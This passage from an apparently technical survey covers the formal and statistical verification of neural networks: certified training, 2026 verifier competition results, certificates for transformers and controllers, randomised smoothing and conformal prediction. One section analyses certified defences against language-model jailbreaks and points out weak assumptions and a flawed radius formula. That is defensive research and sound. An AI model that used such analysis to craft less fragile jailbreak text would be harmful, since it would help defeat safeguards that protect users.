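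Katz and colleagues also described how to prove properties of pairs of inputs. The verifier places two copies of the network side by side, requires their inputs to differ by no more than δ, and searches for a pair whose outputs differ by more than a stated amount. Like a matched-question test, this compares outputs on similar inputs, but a proof would cover every such pair and not just the ones in a benchmark. An insurer could use the same construction to compare two applications that differ only in the name. But the construction doubles the number of neurons, and the search must cover the network's whole input domain, so they managed it only for small networks.

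### Training networks that are easier to verify

A network can withstand strong attacks on most images and still be very hard to verify. In adversarial training, a program searches for small changes to each training image that make the network fail, and the network then trains on the altered images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. The network withstood a strong set of attacks on 73% of the test images. Given up to ten minutes per image, a verifier could prove the network's answer correct under all allowed changes for only 1.2% of the 500 images that De Palma checked.

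How easy a proof is depends on the weights as well as on the behaviour. The following network gives exactly the same output as the earlier example for every x:

$$y = 0.5 - \text{ReLU}\big(0.5 - \text{ReLU}(x)\big)$$

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, now proves the claim in one pass without splitting. The inner neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the outer neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and its output between 0 and 0.5. The output y therefore lies between 0 and 0.5.

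Certified training pushes a network towards weights that allow such proofs. At each step, the training program computes interval bounds on the network's outputs over the whole neighbourhood of a training image. It then calculates the loss as if the correct label had the smallest lead over every other label that these bounds allow. This verified loss is at least as large as the loss on any image in the neighbourhood, so reducing it lowers the limit on how high the loss can be there.

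Training on this loss alone makes networks much less accurate. Most current methods therefore mix it with the loss from an attack, and a method called MTL-IBP does so with a simple weighted average:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verified}}$$

The attack may miss the worst image, so its loss can underestimate the worst-case loss, while the verified loss overestimates it. A larger w favours networks that are easier to verify but usually less accurate.

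Researchers have found that intervals work better for training than tighter bounds, even though they are the loosest bounds available. De Palma attributes this to the interval loss being smoother, which makes it easier to reduce in small steps. After training, a verifier uses the tighter methods to check the finished network.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) measures this drawback by comparing networks of the same design after adversarial training and after certified training. The last column of the table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proved that the network gives the correct label under every allowed change.

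| Images and largest allowed change | Accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy after certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The loss of accuracy is trivial for digits but large for photographs, especially when the allowed change is larger. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images, and the verifier can certify only about a third of the test set. The full loss is probably larger than the table shows, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy too.

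Certified training made these photograph classifiers easier to verify but did not improve their resistance to attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the certified network withstood attacks on 68.4% of test images, compared with 72.4% for the adversarially trained one. The verifier confirmed the certified network's answers on 65.1% of the images, leaving only about 3% on which it withstood the attacks without a proof. A photo-sorting service would want the more accurate, adversarially trained network, while an engineer who has to rule out a failure may prefer the one whose behaviour a verifier can confirm.

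Accuracy is lower on harder images. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's certified networks labelled 28.6% of images correctly, with a certified accuracy of 14.1% for changes of up to 1/255. A comparable adversarially trained network labelled 40.3% correctly.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched systematically for the best settings of older and newer training methods. The newer methods were clearly better for changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where one reached 82.0% accuracy with 64.1% certified. At 8/255, the newer MTL-IBP was more accurate than plain interval training, introduced in 2019 (54.2% against 51.0%), but its certified accuracy was about the same (35.3% against 35.4%). Networks built from a different kind of neuron, which limits how quickly the output can change, do better at 8/255.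 Melis and colleagues report 54.8% accuracy and 40.4% certified for one such network, SortNet.

Many of the published figures are also somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using results on the test images. When Kaulen's team chose settings on separate images instead, the trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy was almost always worse.

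## What verification tools have proved

Proofs that took hours or days in 2017 now take seconds. Reluplex took just under eight hours to prove one property of 42 aircraft networks. In 2026, three verifiers each solved all 186 problems in the standard ACAS Xu set within 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### The 2026 competition

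These results come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Teams submit their tools, and the organisers run them all on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it reaches no conclusion or runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion.

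The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the four leading tools.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The winner solved 94% of the problems, but many were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

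Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They mostly used the Claude Opus 4.8 model. Vibecheck came within 3% of the score of the winner, α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research. It gave no wrong answers on 3,373 problems, but that does not prove its code is correct. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, in which language models write individual bounding rules and each rule must be provably sound.

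### Why a large network can be easier than a small one

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Photo classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
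| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Database and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |

The photo classifier has about 500,000 times as many parameters as the drone controller. Yet PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 photo properties and none of the 68 drone properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

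One reason is the size of the input set. Some photo problems change only one pixel, which leaves few neurons undecided, while the drone problems cover whole ranges of flight states.

How much a tool can prove also depends on how tight its bounds are. The vision transformers use attention, which multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and straight-line bounds on such products are loose. The benchmark's designers kept the models to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the models label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays the same for 123 of 200 images when each colour value changes by up to 1/255. The designers had already removed images whose label an attack could change and images that a simple bound could verify, so this rate does not apply to ordinary images.

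Standard verification programs must fit a network's weights and bounds onto one GPU, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* identifies this memory requirement as the practical limit on network size.

### Proofs about rewordings and pairs of inputs

The sentence classifier comes closest to a proof of consistency under rewording. Its designers took sentences from two collections, one of users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical questions, and generated versions of each sentence by changing characters, words or the whole sentence. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turned every version into a list of numbers, which the benchmark represents with 30 coordinates. The designers then drew the smallest box containing all the versions of a sentence, and the verifier had to show that the classifier gives the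 same, correct label everywhere in the box.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved this for 418 boxes and found a counterexample in each of the other 662. A proof covers all the generated rewordings, and any other sentence whose numbers fall inside the box. It does not cover a rewording that lands outside, and nobody has proved where Sentence-BERT will place a new one. The counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

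Consistency often concerns pairs of inputs, and Katz and colleagues could check pairs only for small networks. Some of the database and video-streaming problems now require that a larger input always give a larger output, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 problems in that set. A new version of the competition's specification language lets a property refer to several runs of one network. In a smaller track that used this version, four tools refuted all 50 properties in a set on monotonicity for the ACAS Xu networks. Monotonicity requires that an output move in only one direction as an input grows.

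### Transformers and language models

For a language model, it is hard even to choose a useful set of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every text in the set. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that texts also lack neighbourhoods that a verifier can easily handle. Researchers therefore usually vary the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model.

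They also need better bounds for attention. Suppose a verifier has to bound the product xy, where x and y each lie between −1 and 1. Two flat upper bounds are

$$xy \le 1 + x - y \qquad \text{and} \qquad xy \le 1 - x + y$$

At x = 1 and y = −1, the product is −1. The first bound gives 3 and the second gives −1, while at x = −1 and y = 1 the first gives −1 and the second gives 3. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two by taking the smaller. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so a verifier can use existing straight-line bounds for ReLU. On 1,400 problems from ten small models that classify the sentiment of a text, this gave tighter results than the earlier method for most problems. The proofs cover all embeddings within a stated distance of those of the original words. *Parameterized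 Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also develops adjustable bounds for the products in attention.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined all of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They asked whether its most probable next token stays the same when each number in the prompt's embeddings can change by up to a given amount. The table shows the results for 50 prompts at each size of change. The last column gives the share of prompts for which an extensive search for attacks found none that changed the token.

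| Largest change | Certified | No successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The largest change is about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates cover no text except the original prompt. They do not show what happens when a user changes a word.

The certificates are not strict proofs, because the method estimates part of the error from a sample of changed embeddings and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, an attack changed the token in two certified cases, so those certificates were wrong. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2 and then found no wrong certificates in 150 checks. But they chose the new factor after seeing those failures, so it does not guarantee that the next certificate will be right.

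Real changes of wording have a much larger effect. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in a prompt with a synonym, and GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be harmless, since a synonym can call for a different continuation.

To understand a language model, researchers often train a simpler network to imitate one of its layers and then interpret the simpler network. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound how far the two can differ over sets of embeddings that include synonyms for each word. In GPT-2's early layers, the bound was about as large as the changes that such inputs cause in the model itself, and in later layers it was larger. Attacks, which search for specific inputs that make the two differ, also found larger differences in later layers, so loose bounds don't fully explain the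 increase. The proofs cover one layer at a time because verifiers cannot yet track a set of inputs through the full model.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of short programs in C-RASP, a language designed to express what transformers can compute. The proofs hold for texts of any length and can establish, for example, that two programs accept exactly the same texts. One such program checks whether the brackets in a text balance. It counts opening and closing brackets, and rejects the text if the closing ones ever outnumber the opening ones or if the totals differ at the end. There is no general way to translate a trained transformer into a C-RASP program, so these proofs do not carry over to GPT-2.

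*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a large language model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt, rather than using existing verification methods, which it says do not readily apply to these models.

### Networks that steer a machine

When a network controls a machine, each output changes the next input. A drone's controller sets the motor speeds, the drone moves, and the new position becomes part of the controller's next input. A proof about one output is not enough, because small errors can build up over thousands of steps.

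Engineers can cover all the steps at once with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V(x) to every state x of the machine. The number is zero at the target state, such as a steady hover, and positive elsewhere. If f(x) is the state one step later, the verifier has to prove that

$$V(f(x)) < V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } 0 < V(x) < c$$

If a drone starts with V below c, V is smaller after one step, so the same condition applies at the next step. A proof about one step therefore covers every later step, so the drone can never leave the region and moves towards the target.

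Each of the 80 problems in the drone benchmark is to prove this condition on a random band of values of V. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved it for 68 bands and found counterexamples in the other 12, so the proofs do not guarantee the condition for the whole region. The benchmark also replaces the physics of flight with a small neural network trained to imitate it, and the proofs do not cover that network's errors.

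Another benchmark, cersyve, uses a network that marks some states of a machine as safe, where each state is described by two to six numbers. The verifier has to prove that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the controller never moves the machine from a marked state to an unmarked one. These proofs cover the machine's entire range of states, not just the neighbourhood of a few examples. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

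Controllers that rely on cameras are harder to verify, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures a camera might take. To verify a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera, researchers put an image generator in front of it. The combined network takes four numbers: the aircraft's position and heading, and two that vary the surroundings. α,β-CROWN checked 60 properties of this network, each requiring the steering output to stay close to that of a simpler linear model. It proved 59 and refuted the other. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce.

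### Wrong answers

Verifiers are programs, so they can contain bugs. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers in the competition, 86 of them on the sentence classifier, and scored zero on that benchmark despite solving 89% of its problems. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 wrong answers, largely because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. These counts include violations reported without a valid counterexample, so not every wrong answer is a false proof.

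The competition can miss false proofs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition counts a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. For example, a tool called SobolBox samples inputs, searches around those that give the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer says openly that such reports are unsound, but the competition counted 204 of them as correct and only two of the tool's answers as wrong.

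The results for the vision transformers are harder to explain. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, while no other tool reported more than α,β-CROWN's 123. On a set of ordinary image classifiers, ACT proved only 35 properties against α,β-CROWN's 127, and it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or some of the 200 proofs may be false. The competition results don't show which explanation is right, because the designers had removed the images for which an attack could find a counterexample.

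Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. SAT ReLU turns logical formulas into networks, so that an input violating the specification exists only if the formula has a solution. Of the 100 formulas, 50 are known to have one. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, but SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that the usual attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN's only mistake was on this benchmark, where NeuralSAT made eight.

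Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build problems that are hard to prove but certain to be true. In one design, each input x first passes through

$$t + \text{ReLU}(\alpha - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - \beta)$$

which equals t for every x between α and β. If the whole input set lies in that range, everything after this step receives the same numbers, and the label cannot change however large the rest of the network is. With such problems, the researchers found several faults in how popular verifiers handle numerical tolerances, and a programming bug. Properties that are true by design can expose false alarms and missed proofs. They can't expose a tool that reports proofs too readily, so benchmarks with hidden counterexamples are still necessary.

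### The gap between the proof and the running program

Even a correct proof may not hold for the program that a company runs, because computers round. Consider the network

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.456)$$

In exact arithmetic, y never exceeds 0.456. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, an input of 10.1 makes the second neuron compute 10.1 − 0.456 = 9.644, which the machine stores as 9.64. The output is then 10.1 − 9.64 = 0.46, which exceeds the proven limit. Real machines keep more digits, so the excess is much smaller, but a property with almost no margin can still fail. The rounding can also change with the load on a server.

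Rounding also complicates the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification's conditions only within a small tolerance. This in effect changed the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the looser version.

The 2026 rules require the input of a counterexample to lie exactly inside the permitted set. The organisers then run the network on that input with fixed software. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. If the violation depends on a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof lose none.

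On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN earned points for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each earned points for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property counted as both true and false, probably because of the tolerance rule. Such a property has practically no safety margin on a real computer.

One way to deal with rounding error is to prove a slightly stronger property, with a margin larger than the possible error. Another is to include rounding in the bounds, as PyRAT can. Its developers promise this protection for calculations on CPUs, but most fast verification runs on GPUs.

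### Proofs that others can check

A verifier can also record its reasoning so that a separate, simpler program can check it. For the earlier claim that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.6 for x between −1 and 1, the record would list the cases x < 0 and x ≥ 0 and the calculation that bounds the output in each.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole range and that the arithmetic in each is right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or the bounds, so a bug in the search can't get a false proof accepted, though it may waste time. The checker can also use exact fractions, which removes the effect of rounding in the verifier. For a larger network, the proof record lists every case, with the multipliers that combine known inequalities into the required bound. This record can be very long, since a single property may need more than a million splits.

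With such records, users would have to trust only the checker, so it would matter much less that a language model wrote most of Vibecheck. Users would still have to make sure that the specification is the right one and that the deployed program computes the same function as the network in the proof. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring checkable proofs is a longer-term goal of the competition. Until then, most of its "proved" verdicts depend on the verifier's own code being correct.

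## Statistical certificates

Randomised smoothing, unlike a verifier, treats the network as a black box. It runs the network many times on noisy copies of an input and uses the results to calculate how far the input can move before the answer could change. The certificate has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. Conformal prediction, another statistical method, outputs a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

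### A majority vote under noise

Take an image classifier f and an image x. Smoothing adds a separate random number to every colour value in x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and records the label that f gives the noisy image. It repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise, and the most common label becomes the answer. The whole procedure is a new classifier g, called the smoothed classifier:

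$$g(x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how stable this vote is. Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the label A to every image within distance R of x, where

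$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The other labels have a combined probability of at most 1 − p_A, so setting p_B to that value gives the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A at least 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers a change of 0.64 to one value, or of 0.064 to each of 100 values. Nobody would notice if every colour value in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels were raised by one step out of 255, but the certificate does not cover that change because its distance is 1.52.

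The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design. But the certificate applies to g, so a company that wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote and not just the network. Like a proof of local robustness, the certificate guarantees only consistency.

### Why the label cannot change

The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it. Replacing x with another image at distance d shifts the whole cloud by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most of the votes come from much the same images as before.

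To find the worst case, imagine an opponent who designs f so that A wins 90% of the vote in the old cloud and as little as possible in the new one. The opponent should give the label A to the images that become rarest after the move. How much rarer an image becomes depends only on its position along the direction of the move, so the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. For this f, the new share of votes for A is

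$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a move of 0.3 reduces the worst-case share from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where A loses its majority. Since such an f could exist, nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. A real network may well be stable beyond its certified radius.

### How the number of runs limits the radius

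Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 runs to guess the winning label and then 100,000 fresh runs to find a lower limit on p_A with 99.9% confidence. For that limit to reach 0.9, the label must win about 90.3% of 100,000 runs, or about 93% of 1,000. If the lower limit is 0.5 or less, the procedure abstains.

If all n runs agree, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.001 to the power 1/n, not that it is exactly 1. The reasoning is the same as for a driving record without failures. This lower bound caps the radius, as the table shows for σ = 0.5.

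| Unanimous runs | Lower limit on p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million runs. More noise raises the cap but also obscures the image. For a radius of 0.5, the best noise level Cohen and colleagues tried was 0.25, and at that level the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ordinary images correctly. For a radius of 3, they needed a noise level of 1, and accuracy fell to 44%.

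The remaining 0.1% is the chance that sampling error produces a false certificate, so 50,000 images could yield up to 50 false certificates on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with exact guarantees, argues that this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more runs. The second point is overstated, because with 100,000 unanimous runs, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. Exact verifiers can also be wrong because of bugs, and nobody knows how likely those are.

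### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An image counts towards certified accuracy if the system labels it correctly and its certificate reaches the stated radius. The table compares the 2019 results with two systems from 2025. The ordinary accuracy figures are for the version used at a radius of 0.5.

| System | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
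|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The newer systems do better mainly because they deal with the noise before or during classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The cleaned copies contain errors, so the method also trained the classifier on the copies that mislead it most. The paper certified only 100 images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trained one network to handle the noise and classify the image in a single pass, and certified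 500 images.

Smoothing still reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6% for a large classifier without any protection, about 10 points more than either system in the table, though the underlying networks differ. Results for the same method also vary a great deal. For DensePure, a diffusion method from 2022, one published table lists 67.0% certified at a radius of 1.0, but Lei and colleagues got 38.4% when they ran it with a classifier that scored 81% on ordinary images.

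Even so, smoothing certifies a much larger share of photographs than verifiers can. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56% of their images at a radius of 1.5, which is almost large enough to cover every change of one step in 255 to each colour value. De Palma's figure for such one-step changes was 14.1%, on shrunken images. That figure rests on proofs, however, whereas each smoothing certificate has a 0.1% chance of error.

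The drawback is that certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. At that speed, certifying a standard set of 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 hours on one GPU, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026). *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.0 minutes per image for plain smoothing, and 25.6 and 36.5 minutes for two methods that use diffusion models. The single-pass design is much faster. The largest network that Lei and colleagues trained took 101 seconds with 100,000 runs, and a smaller one took 6 seconds with 10,000 runs and still certified 62.6% of images at a radius of 0.5.

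A prediction without a certificate takes less computation, because a clear majority shows up after a few votes. With 100 runs, Cohen and colleagues' procedure answered in 0.15 seconds, was right on 65% of images, and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 runs, it abstained on 1%. Someone who alters an image can still push the vote close to a tie and make the procedure abstain, even inside the certified radius.

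In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the network runs by approximating the network near x with a linear formula, deriving an approximate distribution of the votes, and sampling from that. On small devices, their method was up to 494 times as fast. But the confidence limit then applies to the approximate votes, so the certificate depends on how well the approximation fits the real network.

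### Deleting words instead of adding noise

Smoothing for text uses random changes that make sense for words, such as deleting some of them, because adding a number like 0.3 to a word has no meaning. Software can add noise to the embeddings instead, but the certified radius may then contain no other text, as with the certificates for GPT-2.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies text classifiers by deleting each token at random with probability ψ, classifying what is left, and taking the majority label over many repetitions. The certificate covers every text within a stated edit distance of the input, which is the fewest tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other.

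Random deletion is enough to cover all three kinds of edit because it can remove the difference between two texts. Suppose someone replaces r tokens. With probability ψ to the power r, the procedure deletes all of the affected positions, and what remains is the same as it would have been for the original text. The replacement can change the vote only in the other cases, so the new share of votes for A satisfies

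$$p_A' \;\ge\; p_A - (1 - \psi^r)$$

If the method deletes 90% of tokens and A has at least 90% of the votes, four replacements leave A with at least 0.9 − (1 − 0.9⁴) = 0.556, which is still a majority. Five could reduce its share to 0.49, so the certificate covers only four. Even certifying four requires a classifier that is right nearly all the time when given only a tenth of the words. At a deletion rate of 50%, this bound cannot certify even one replacement.

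Long texts survive heavy deletion better than short ones, so Huang and colleagues let the deletion rate depend on the length. Changing a text's length then also changes the rate, which makes the proof harder, but they derive a valid bound. In their tests, the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude.

This certificate needs no assumption about the classifier, and its mathematics holds for any text, but edit distance is a poor measure of meaning. When 600 lives are at stake, changing "200 people will be saved" to "400 people will die" takes three edits and describes the same outcome, while changing "saved" to "killed" takes one edit and reverses the meaning. Any certificate with a radius large enough to include the harmless rewording therefore also requires the classifier to give the reversed sentence the same label. A radius small enough to exclude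 the reversal also excludes the rewording.

### Certificates for language models

Several recent certificates concern whether a language model still refuses a harmful request when someone adds text designed to make it comply. SmoothLLM, a method from 2023, makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and refuses if most copies lead to a refusal. Its original guarantee assumes that the added text always stops working once at least k of its characters have changed.

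Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on two open models with 7 billion parameters each. The added text worked less and less often as they changed more characters, but its success rate never fell to zero. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that the added text fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. For one model and one kind of added text, they fitted the success rate after k changes as

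$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

This falls below 5% at k = 6, and they calculate that a vote over 10 copies will then refuse at least 95% of the time. The new assumption describes their data better, but they took ε from texts they had already collected. A new text can be less fragile, and its author may have designed it that way. The 95% is therefore a prediction for texts like those in the sample, whereas the theorem for images covers every change within the radius.

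Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs each altered copy, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it, so that the model receives readable text. Their theorem states how often a single copy must lead to a refusal for the vote over N copies to refuse with probability at least 1 − ε:

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}$$

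For 95% reliability, α has to be at least 0.89 with 10 copies and 0.62 with 100. The theorem is true for independent copies, but it only describes how voting amplifies an existing majority. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that refusals become more common at some minimum rate as the alterations get stronger. The theorem does not ensure this for an untried prompt, and too much alteration can destroy the harmful request that the model is supposed to recognise.

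Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim for a certificate closer to the one for images. They hide most of the user's tokens at random, leaving k visible, and take a majority vote on whether the prompt is safe. They assume that the application protects its own instructions and that the user's text differs from a reference text in only a limited number of tokens. An application can enforce the protection, but someone who writes a prompt from scratch need not stay within the token limit.

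Their published formula for the radius is also flawed. It certifies R edits whenever the winning label's lead, as a share of the votes, exceeds 1 − 2P, where P is the probability that none of the edited tokens is among those kept. Suppose a prompt has three tokens and the method keeps one. Keeping either of the first two produces the answer "safe", and keeping the third produces "harmful", so "safe" leads by one third. For a single edit, P is two thirds and the required lead is −1/3, so the formula certifies the result. Yet editing one of the two "safe" tokens can change the vote to two to one for "harmful". Because an edit can take votes from one label and give them to the other, the required lead should be 2(1 − P). That is two thirds in this example, so the corrected formula would not certify the prompt.

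Of these certificates, only the one for text classifiers has assumptions that users can rely on, and it covers a choice among fixed labels. A majority vote over whole answers is hard even to define, because two answers can agree but be worded differently.

### Sets of answers with a chosen coverage

Conformal prediction works with any model that can score possible answers. Suppose a model suggests diagnoses, and a hospital wants a list that contains the right one 90% of the time. The hospital collects 999 past cases with known diagnoses, called calibration cases. For each case, it calculates a score for how badly the correct diagnosis fits the model's output, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave that diagnosis. It then sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest as a threshold.

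For a new patient, the list contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, that is every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for bronchitis and 10% for asthma, the list contains pneumonia and bronchitis.

To see why this works, add the new patient's score for the correct diagnosis to the 999 others. If the new case is no different in kind from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The list contains the correct diagnosis if that rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted error rate of γ, the threshold is the score with rank

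$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\gamma) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be realistic. A bad model simply produces long lists, and a list of every possible diagnosis is always right. The 90% is also an average over the possible sets of calibration cases. With 999 cases, the actual coverage of a particular threshold usually lies between 88% and 92%.

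The method needs the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition. The condition fails if the hospital buys a new scanner, if a different kind of patient starts to arrive, or if users choose their inputs after seeing how the system responds.

### Failures that the average hides

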